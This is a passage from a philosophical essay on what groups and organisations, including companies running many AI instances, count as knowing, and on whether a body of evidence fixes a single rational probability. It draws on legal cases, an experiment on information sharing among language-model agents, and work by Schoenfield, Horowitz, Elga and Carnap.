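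The models could use the missing facts once they had them. On 18 problems, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its information in its first message. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3 to 98.2 percent. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised accuracy only to 46.7 percent on three problems. A short protocol that didn't force full disclosure did better than this instruction. In each of two rounds, every agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summed up the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. With this protocol, GPT-4.1 reached 80 percent and two Gemini models reached 73 and 74 percent.

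The gap between 30.1 and 80.7 percent is partly due to how the researchers chose the problems. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of them, and the researchers kept only those that it usually solved with all the facts and rarely solved without them. The agents also didn't know that they had different information, whereas a lead model that hands out the files does. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and later ones may be better at asking for information. But these limitations don't easily explain the results with forced disclosure, because the models, problems and facts were the same and only the rule for sharing changed.

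On the test proposed above, the warning about the dam is part of the group's evidence when the rules require agents to disclose it, but not when agents usually vote without mentioning it. An agent that votes for West City may be doing what its own evidence supports. But the agent that knows how high the river is has good reason to ask whether more water is coming, and can be at fault for not asking. Whoever set up the discussion can also be at fault for its rules.

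### United States v. Bank of New England

Courts had to decide what organisations know long before organisations used AI. *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), a federal appeals decision from the First Circuit, concerned a rule that banks must report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, James McDonough withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until it received a grand jury subpoena, and a jury convicted it of wilfully failing to report them.

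The trial judge had told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their work. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, another a second part and another the rest, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that a jury could then convict it merely for poor internal communication. The appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide up knowledge and can't plead innocence on the grounds that no single employee saw its full significance. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* explains that without this rule, managers could split up the work so that no employee ever knew enough to make the company guilty.

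The case gives the sum account less support than this suggests. The jury could not convict on collective knowledge alone. It also had to find that an employee wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank showed "flagrant organizational indifference". A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report McDonough because he was a good customer, so the jury may not have needed to combine what different employees knew. Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) notes that the collective knowledge doctrine appears only sporadically in the case law. Diamantis objects in *Functional Corporate Knowledge* that corporate law applies the same doctrine of knowledge to all companies, whatever their size and industry.

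If courts applied the sum rule to AI instances, they would treat a company as knowing everything any user had typed to any instance. They would then treat a company that separates conversations to protect its users the same as one that separates its staff to avoid learning the truth. The test of flagrant indifference can distinguish the two companies, because it depends on what the organisation did to inform its staff and check their work.

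### Quoine v. B2C2

Adding up employees' knowledge doesn't help if no employee was aware of the transaction. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered trades between computer programs on a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make matching changes to the program that supplied most of the exchange's orders. The exchange's software then wrongly flagged two customers as possibly unable to repay their loans, and bought Ether for them at the best price available. B2C2's program was offering Ether at 10 Bitcoin each, about 250 times the market rate, because that was its fallback price when there were too few other orders to go by. B2C2 received about 3,092 Bitcoin for 309 Ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

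Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers were mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew it or should have known. The majority looked to what Maxime Boonen, the director who had written nearly all of B2C2's program, knew. It asked whether he wrote the program with actual or constructive knowledge that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept such an offer, and meant to profit from the mistake. What he learned later would also count if he then let the program run to exploit the error. The majority found that he had no such knowledge and ruled for B2C2 on the contracts. Asia Law Network cites an urgent email asking Quoine to call about a database breakdown as evidence of his good faith.

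One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) describes his approach as an adaptation of the existing rules. Mance would have let a court set a contract aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have found the mistake obvious. That person could consider the price on the day of the trade, which Boonen could not have known when he wrote the program.

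The majority's approach depends on the program being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, so the programmer has already settled what it will do in each situation. A language model's developers have not settled its choices in this way, and Kingsley Napley notes that the trial court left disputes involving AI to later decisions. If an AI agent trades with both the market rate and an offer at 250 times that rate in its context window, it has strong evidence that the buyer is mistaken, even if its programmer never thought of the possibility. Mance's question is the better one for such a system, because looking only at the programmer's knowledge would leave that evidence out.

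### The Tumbler Ridge warning

A current legal dispute concerns how OpenAI handled an internal warning. In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) describes lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's automated system flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier. According to the lawsuits, a safety team recommended telling the police, but company leaders overruled it and closed the account. OpenAI denies that the executive blamed in the lawsuits took part in the original decision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for the failure to report the account. Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court in September to dismiss the cases.

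If the allegations are true, the warning reached people who could act on it. In that case, OpenAI had the evidence on any reasonable account of group evidence, and the question is whether it made the wrong decision.

The shooter's second ChatGPT account is a better test of these theories. According to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that this account stayed active after it removed the first. The company has since promised to improve its detection of repeat offenders, which suggests that it had not linked the two accounts. If so, the instances that answered the second account had only their own context windows to judge by, while OpenAI's records contained a strong reason for caution. On the sum account, OpenAI had all of this evidence. On the test proposed above, the earlier warning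 was part of OpenAI's evidence about the second account only if its procedures could have linked the two in time. If they could not, OpenAI may still be at fault for lacking such procedures. In December 2026, a US federal judge ordered the release of the chat records with most redactions removed, which may show how much each account revealed.

### Privacy walls

Some information should not be shared between instances. An instance that advises one patient should not normally read another patient's conversations, even if the two patients' conversations together would reveal something that neither does alone. This privacy restriction limits what each instance can use, but several duties remain.

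Instances on both sides of the wall still have to act well on the evidence they have. Suppose a patient tells one instance that drug A made her ill. That instance should take the report seriously, tell her how to report the reaction, and use any channel the hospital provides for safety warnings. Another instance, advising Jill, does nothing wrong by recommending A if no warning has reached it. But it shouldn't tell Jill that no patient has reported a problem, because it can see only her conversation.

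The hospital also has a duty to find out what it can learn without breaching anyone's privacy. *Permissible Knowledge Pooling* (2024) uses a logic that can express what one agent would know if it also had another agent's information. This helps identify which message someone needs, and that message can often be very small.

Suppose 10,000 patients take drug A from a new batch, each advised by a separate AI instance. One batch in a thousand is contaminated. A contaminated batch causes a bad reaction in 3 percent of patients, and a sound one in 1 percent. An instance that sees a single reaction should raise the probability of contamination only from 0.1 to about 0.3 percent. But each instance could add one to a shared counter whenever it sees a reaction, without sharing names or any text from its conversation. The total would then be about 100 for a sound batch and about 300 for a contaminated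 one. Chance would rarely move either total by more than 50, so a count near 300 would make contamination practically certain.

If a hospital could run such a counter cheaply but chose not to, it could not use its privacy wall as a defence. If it avoided counting because it suspected what the total would show, a court might also find that it knew. The Singapore Court of Appeal treats deliberately shutting one's eyes to the obvious as actual knowledge.

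Some warnings can't be reduced to a number. If one user describes a plan to kill a named person, removing the names would make the warning useless. The organisation therefore has to decide in advance how serious and credible a threat must be before a person may read the conversation and contact the police. It also ought to tell users about that exception before they type anything.

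## Whether a body of evidence fixes one probability

The hospital's counter could settle whether the new batch was contaminated because the example included every number needed for the calculation. Evidence rarely comes with such numbers. Suppose Jill and Omar, the doctor who had been on leave, have now shared everything they know about drug C. Jill thinks C is 99 percent likely to be the cure, and Omar thinks it is 95 percent likely. With the values used for Jill's drugs, C is worth 89 by her probability and 45 by his, while the safe drug A is worth 80. So Jill would give C and Omar would give A. Must at least one of them have misjudged the evidence?

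Uniqueness is the thesis that a body of evidence makes at most one attitude to a claim rational, be it belief, suspended judgement or a credence. Permissivists hold that some bodies of evidence allow more than one. If permissivists are right, Jill and Omar may both be reasoning well, and what a doctor ought to do depends on something besides her evidence.

### A pill instead of evidence

*Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield 2014) discusses an argument by Roger White, a leading defender of uniqueness. Applied to a jury, the argument supposes that the evidence makes it rational to believe that the defendant is guilty and also rational to believe that she is innocent. A juror could study the evidence and reach a conclusion, or he could pick one of two pills at random, one of which would make him believe she is guilty and the other that she is innocent. Permissivists seem committed to saying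 that his belief will be rational either way. They then have to explain why anyone who cared about the truth would study the evidence.

Richard Feldman has a similar worry about arbitrary beliefs. A detective has strong evidence against Lefty and equally strong evidence against Righty, and knows that only one of them committed the crime. She should suspend judgement rather than pick one, and Feldman thinks the same goes for anyone whose evidence supports two incompatible beliefs equally well.

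Schoenfield replies that what people ought to believe depends on their epistemic standards as well as their evidence. Standards are a way of getting from evidence to degrees of confidence, and part of having them is expecting them to lead to the truth. No reasonable standards would lead the detective to believe both that Lefty did it and that Righty did. But two people with different reasonable standards may weigh the same testimony differently. The juror should refuse the pill because it might give him a belief that conflicts with his standards, or replace them with others he now considers less reliable.

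A permissivist can't defend his standards without relying on them, but Schoenfield points out that a defender of uniqueness can't either. In *Permissivism and the arbitrariness objection*, Simpson argues that this reply doesn't remove the arbitrariness, and proposes a different reply that also relies on standards.

The reply explains why Jill would refuse the pill, but it helps John less, because he has no standards of his own for weighing drug trials. If Jill's and Omar's standards are equally rational, then whether he gets C or A depends on who is on duty, which for him is much like getting a pill chosen at random. A permissivist could tell him to compare how often each doctor's past estimates were right. But records that favoured one doctor would be further evidence about C, which both doctors would have to take into account.

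### Dinosaurs, ravens and a room of ten people

The case for permissivism begins with ordinary disagreements. Gideon Rosen observes that palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and that juries split over difficult cases, without anyone necessarily being unreasonable. Alvin Goldman points out that such people rarely share all their evidence. One juror, for example, may have learned from experience that people who answer in a certain way are often lying.

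Schoenfield accepts this explanation for some disagreements but doubts that it covers the palaeontologists, whose relevant evidence is mostly in books and papers they have all read. If tiny differences in background could explain their dispute, a philosopher who had visited more grocery stores in Ohio might have relevant evidence about dinosaurs that an expert lacked, which is absurd. But experts also differ in ways that are plainly relevant. One may have handled more fossils, and another may know which laboratories are careless with dates.

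Schoenfield's other argument concerns exact thresholds. Uniqueness seems to require a precise number of ravens, all of them black, that someone must see before it is rational to believe that all ravens are black, so that 28 might be enough and 27 too few. It is hard to believe that being rational would let anyone find that number, or tell that a credence should be 0.232 and not 0.233.

A defender of uniqueness can answer that the right threshold is indeterminate, like the boundary between bald and not bald. That is different from saying that several are permissible. For Jill, there might be no fact about whether 0.983 or 0.984 is the right probability for C, even though 0.95 is definitely wrong. Vague boundaries therefore don't show that she and Omar can both be right.

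Ross (2021), in *Alleged Counterexamples to Uniqueness*, restricts uniqueness to ideal rationality, which allows no mistakes about what the evidence supports. Suppose two jurors, Smith and Jones, reach opposite conclusions because each trusts a different expert witness slightly too much. Both may be rational in the ordinary sense, which tolerates small mistakes, but neither is ideally rational. The intuition that careful jurors can reasonably disagree doesn't show whether they are ideally rational or only close to it.

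Ross applies this to an example by Matthew Kopec and Michael Titelbaum. Ten people with the same evidence but different ways of reasoning judge a series of hypotheses. Each time, nine agree and one dissents. The majority is always right, and the dissenter changes unpredictably, so each person is right 90 percent of the time. Kopec and Titelbaum think that all ten ways of reasoning are rational. Ross thinks this assumes what they need to prove. The case even slightly favours uniqueness, since a majority that is always right suggests that the dissenter has misread the evidence each time.

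Ross does accept one counterexample to uniqueness. In it, an all-powerful God promises to make it rain in Canberra tomorrow if you believe it will, and to keep it dry if you believe it won't, so either belief is certain to be true. Ross therefore limits uniqueness to beliefs whose accuracy doesn't depend on whether the person holds them. The exception doesn't apply to Jill, because her opinion of C doesn't affect what C does.

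### Weighing truth against error

William James observed that people want both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that these aims can conflict. A person who believed everything would believe every truth, but the sure way to avoid error is to believe nothing. Thomas Kelly suggests that there may be several reasonable ways to balance these aims. Horowitz, in *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"*, illustrates the suggestion with two people who have the same evidence about an election. The one who cares more about believing truths is 70 percent confident that the Democrat will win, while the one who cares more about avoiding error is 60 percent confident.

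Horowitz argues that their different aims can't justify these different credences. Different ways of balancing the two aims correspond to different penalties for inaccuracy. Suppose someone's probability for a claim is *p* and she is considering adopting the credence *x*. Two common measures of her expected penalty are:

- Squared: *p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*²
- Logarithmic: −*p* log *x* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *x*)

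The logarithmic penalty is far harsher on confident mistakes and has no upper limit, but both expected penalties are lowest when *x* = *p*. Someone who starts at 0.7 should therefore stay at 0.7, however much she fears being wrong. The usual rule for learning from evidence also minimises expected inaccuracy on either measure, so two people who start with the same credences and learn the same things should end with the same credences.

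Minimizing a penalty equal to the plain distance from the truth does require moving. At *p* = 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.7 − 0.4*x*, which is lowest at *x* = 1. But this is a very bad way to learn, because a person who followed it would turn every leaning into certainty before the next piece of evidence arrived.

James's observation is more plausible for outright belief. Two people who both have a credence of 0.9 might reasonably disagree about whether that is enough to say "I believe it". Their disagreement wouldn't affect the choice between A and C, which depends on the probabilities themselves.

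According to Horowitz, the two people in the election example must have had different probabilities before they saw the evidence. The same could be true of Jill and Omar. Suppose their shared evidence is 19 times as likely if C is the cure as if it is not. Someone who began at 50 percent should move to 95 percent, and someone who began at 84 percent should move to 99 percent. If only one starting point is rational, at most one of the doctors is right.

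### Where the first probabilities come from

Williamson's account of evidence as knowledge also needs a starting probability measure, because the probability of a hypothesis given everything an agent knows depends on how probable it was before she knew anything. He describes this measure as something like the intrinsic plausibility of hypotheses before any investigation, but does not define it.

Rudolf Carnap tried to derive such a measure from general principles. In a system that he published in 1952, an agent has seen *n* cases, a certain outcome has occurred in *m* of them, and her language distinguishes *k* possible outcomes. The probability that the next case will have that outcome is

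(*m* + λ/*k*) ÷ (*n* + λ).

The parameter λ controls how slowly she learns. She reasons as if she had already seen λ cases, divided equally among the *k* outcomes.

Suppose 100 patients with John's complaint have taken C and it cured them all. The only other possible outcome is death, which the language may represent as one outcome or as two with different causes.

| λ | Outcomes the language distinguishes | Probability that C will cure John | Expected value of C |
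|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cure, death | 0.985 | 84 |
| 10 | Cure, death | 0.955 | 50 |
| 3 | Cure, death from liver failure, death from heart failure | 0.981 | 79 |

Jill ought to give C in the first row and A in the other two, although the patients' records are the same in all three. Those records don't determine λ or how finely to classify deaths. The differences would hardly matter with 10,000 cures, but doctors often have to decide with much less evidence.

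Spreading probability evenly over the possibilities seems to avoid such choices, but Schoenfield (2019), in *Permissivism and the Value of Rationality*, mentions a well-known difficulty, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's cube factory. The factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 centimetre long, and we know nothing else about how it sets their size. What is the probability that the next cube's side is at most half a centimetre?

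| Quantity spread evenly | When the side is at most 1/2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a side | Length at most 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | Area at most 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Volume | Volume at most 1/8 | 1/8 |

All three calculations describe the same cubes, and each spreads the probability evenly. Averaging the three answers doesn't help, because there are more than three ways to describe a cube's size. Spreading the probability evenly over the *r*th power of the length gives (1/2)*ʳ*, so we can get any probability strictly between 0 and 1 by choosing a suitable positive *r*. If we learned that a worker sets the length by spinning a dial, that further evidence would give us a reason to spread the probability evenly over length.

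Schoenfield reports that defenders of uniqueness mostly don't expect a project like Carnap's to succeed. They accept that one starting measure may be the right one even if nothing explains why. This position is coherent, but it raises the question of what anyone would gain by using that measure.

Schoenfield presents this question as a story about a missionary who offers villagers pills that will give them the uniquely rational credences. The villagers already reason in ways they think lead to the truth, and those ways permit several credences. Their chief asks whether the uniquely rational credence is more accurate than the others. The missionary can't promise that, because a rational credence can be far from the truth. He also can't rely on the fact that a perfectly rational person would expect her own credences to be the most accurate, since even she might be unsure which credences are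 rational.

If everyone used the same measure, Jill could also adopt Omar's conclusion without finding out how he weighs evidence. A defender of uniqueness could cite this benefit, but any shared measure would provide it, even one chosen by convention, so it gives no reason to think that only one measure is correct.

### Ranges of probability

Perhaps the evidence about the cubes doesn't support any single number. Elga opposes this view in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (2010), but gives an example in its favour. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems unreasonable to say that the next object has exactly a 54 percent chance of being toothpaste, however much computing power a person has, because the evidence is too unspecific.

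James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, recommends responding to such evidence with the set of all probability functions that the evidence does not exclude. A person's probability for a claim is then usually a range, such as 10 to 80 percent. This view is compatible with uniqueness, since the evidence might require one particular set.

Deciding what belongs in the set is the hard part. If it includes every way of spreading probability over the cubes, the answer ranges from just above 0 to just below 1. A set that is too broad can also prevent learning. With two outcomes and every positive λ in Carnap's formula, the probability that C will cure the next patient ranges from just above 1/2 to just below 1 after 100 cures, and the range is the same after a million. Restricting λ to values between 1 and 10 gives a sensible range of 0.955 to 0.995 after 100 cures, but those limits then need to be justified.

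Elga's objection is about action. Let H be the claim that it will rain tomorrow. Suppose someone who cares only about money has a probability range of 10 to 80 percent for H. She knows that she will be offered two bets, one right after the other, and that her opinion of H won't change in between.

| Choice | Result if H is true | Result if H is false | Expected value over the range |
|---|---|---|---|
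| First bet only | −$10 | +$15 | From $12.50 down to −$5 |
| Second bet only | +$15 | −$10 | From −$7.50 up to $10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 | $5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A person with a single probability *p* should accept the first bet if *p* is below 0.6 and the second if *p* is above 0.4, so she will always accept at least one. For the person with the range, each bet looks good on some of her probabilities and bad on others, so it seems that she may decline either, and therefore both. But accepting both would have left her $5 richer whatever the weather, and Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would turn that down.

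She could avoid the problem by using the midpoint of her range, 45 percent, at which both bets are worth taking. Elga objects that she would then set a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. If her evidence is too unspecific for an exact probability, it should also be too unspecific for an exact price.

On another proposal, declining the first bet narrows her range to between 60 and 80 percent, so she must accept the second. By the same reasoning, wearing a rain poncho would make her more confident that it will rain, although her choice of clothes is not evidence about the weather.

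A third suggestion is that when she declines the first bet, she should plan to accept the second. Elga replies that the second bet has the same possible results whether or not anyone offered her the first, so if she cares only about money, declining it can't be irrational in one case and rational in the other. Elga makes the same reply to those who say that each refusal is rational and only the sequence is irrational.

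Isaac Levi accepted that a rational person could decline both bets. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, instead argue that Elga relies on overly strong principles of rationality, and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions without following those principles. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argues that Elga has not established everything the objection requires.

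The planning proposal is better than Elga allows. Before the first bet, the person can compare all four combinations of accepting and declining and see that declining both bets is worse than accepting both. She therefore has a good reason to adopt a plan other than declining both, and a plan is of little use if she reconsiders it as though she had never made it. Elga assumes that only future results can matter to her at the second bet, but defenders of planning deny this.

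Even if the objection succeeds, it doesn't support uniqueness. Elga notes that a rational person might have to adopt an exact credence while the evidence permits several. Jill could then bet consistently at 0.99 and Omar at 0.95.

Suppose instead that both doctors accept the whole range of probabilities from 0.95 to 0.99 for C, so that the expected value of C runs from 45 to 89. A lenient rule permits any option that does best on some probability in the range, so they may give either drug. A more cautious rule, proposed by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, requires the option whose lowest expected value is highest, so they ought to give A. The cautious rule suits a decision that could kill someone, but it needs to be applied to whole plans, because an agent who applied it separately to each of Elga's bets would decline both.

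### One probability for an ideal reasoner, several for limited ones

Ross's restriction to ideal rationality suggests that evidence might fix one probability for a reasoner without limits but leave more than one open to people who can't finish the calculation. Suppose the doctors' files describe 1,000 past cases in which either B or C was the cure. Two complicated features, F and G, help predict which. John has both, but working out from his test results whether he has F takes all the time a doctor has, and so does working out whether he has G.

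| Past patients | Number | C was the cure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had F, with or without G | 500 | 495 | 99 percent |
| Had G, with or without F | 500 | 475 | 95 percent |
| Had both F and G | 100 | 97 | 97 percent |

An unlimited reasoner would work out that John has both features and arrive at 97 percent. At that probability C is worth 67, so she would give A. Jill works out only that John has F, arrives at 99 percent and gives C. Omar works out only that John has G, arrives at 95 percent and gives A. Both methods are reliable in that their percentages match what happened to past patients. If neither doctor had reason to expect one feature to be more informative, both used their time well.

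This is permissive in one respect, because two doctors with the same files can reasonably arrive at different probabilities. But the two have completed different reasoning. If Jill knows that John has F and doesn't know about G, 99 percent is the only probability her files support, and if Omar tells her about G, she should change it to 97. Uniqueness could still hold for a body of evidence together with the reasoning someone has completed. The evidence leaves open which feature to work out first, much as Naoko could read either of her two test results.

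Completed reasoning doesn't always produce a single probability. Two logical inductors can both satisfy the logical induction criterion and still assign different probabilities to an unproved theorem for a long time.

An agent's limits can also restrict which credences it can have. Horowitz discusses Sarah Moss's example of a scientist who will change someone's credence from 0.7 to either 0.6 or 0.8 and lets her choose. Both options have an expected squared penalty of 0.22, but 0.6 has the lower expected logarithmic penalty. So the balance between truth and error, which made no difference to people free to adopt any credence, can matter to an agent that has to round. Horowitz doubts that this supports permissivism, because it is unclear which credences a person can adopt. The available credences are much clearer for a program that can report only 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8.

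### When AI models disagree

Researchers can try to test uniqueness by giving several language models, or several runs of one model, exactly the same text, but a range of answers does not show that the evidence permits all of them. For example, a hospital might give a model all the evidence about C, ask ten times how likely C is to be the cure, and get answers from 0.95 to 0.99.

Some of the answers may be mistakes. If a model gave the price of the ball in the bat-and-ball puzzle as 10 cents in half of its runs and 5 cents in the other half, nobody would conclude that both answers were correct. Mistakes about probability are harder to identify because there is often no agreed answer to compare them with.

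Runs may also differ because a model samples its words at random. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3 when asked whether C is the cure. Ten runs will produce about seven yeses and three noes, even though the model's credence, on Hofweber and colleagues' measure, is 0.7 every time. If the model thinks before answering, it also writes different reasoning into its context window on each run. By the time they answer, the runs resemble Jill and Omar after they had worked out different features.

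Different models have different background information. One may recall a trial that another never encountered in training. If what a model can readily recall counts as its evidence, the two models have different evidence even when their prompts are identical.

A number that a model writes may also not be its credence. In *Can machines be uncertain?*, Rosa (2026) distinguishes uncertainty in the information an AI system has from uncertainty in the system itself, which matches the distinction between evidential probability and credence. Rosa suggests that a stored probability is the system's own uncertainty only if it has the right effects. For example, a system that gives a claim a probability of 0.9 should give its denial 0.1 when asked. Suppose a model has the values of the outcomes, writes that C is 95 percent likely to be the cure, and still recommends C over A. By Rosa's test, the figure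 may not reflect any credence that guides the model's choices.

An experiment could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could invent the drugs and trials, so that no model had relevant background information, and supply everything in the prompt. Some questions would have a known answer, such as the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn with 70 red balls out of 100. Variation in the answers to these would show how much sampling and faulty arithmetic contribute. Other questions would resemble the cube factory. If answers to those varied far more, and still did after the models read one another's reasoning, permissivism would become more plausible. But measuring models' answers cannot settle which answers they ought to give, so a defender of uniqueness could still say that the models had different starting probabilities and that at most one of these was rational.

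Jackson and LaFore point out that permissivism affects whether people should change their minds when someone equally well informed disagrees. If both opinions are rational, each person may have less reason to give way. But a hospital whose model gives different probabilities on different runs still has to choose a drug, and it has no standards that favour the run that gives 0.99 over the run that gives 0.95. It can do better by averaging the two answers than by picking one at random. If C is the cure, the squared-error penalties for the two answers are 0.0001 and 0.0025, which average 0.0013, while the penalty for 0.97 is 0.0009. If C is not the cure, the average penalty is 0.9413 and the penalty for 0.97 is 0.9409.

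At 0.97, the hospital should recommend A, whereas acting on a single run would give some patients A and others C by chance. But averaging can't correct mistakes that all the runs share, and neither can agreement between copies.
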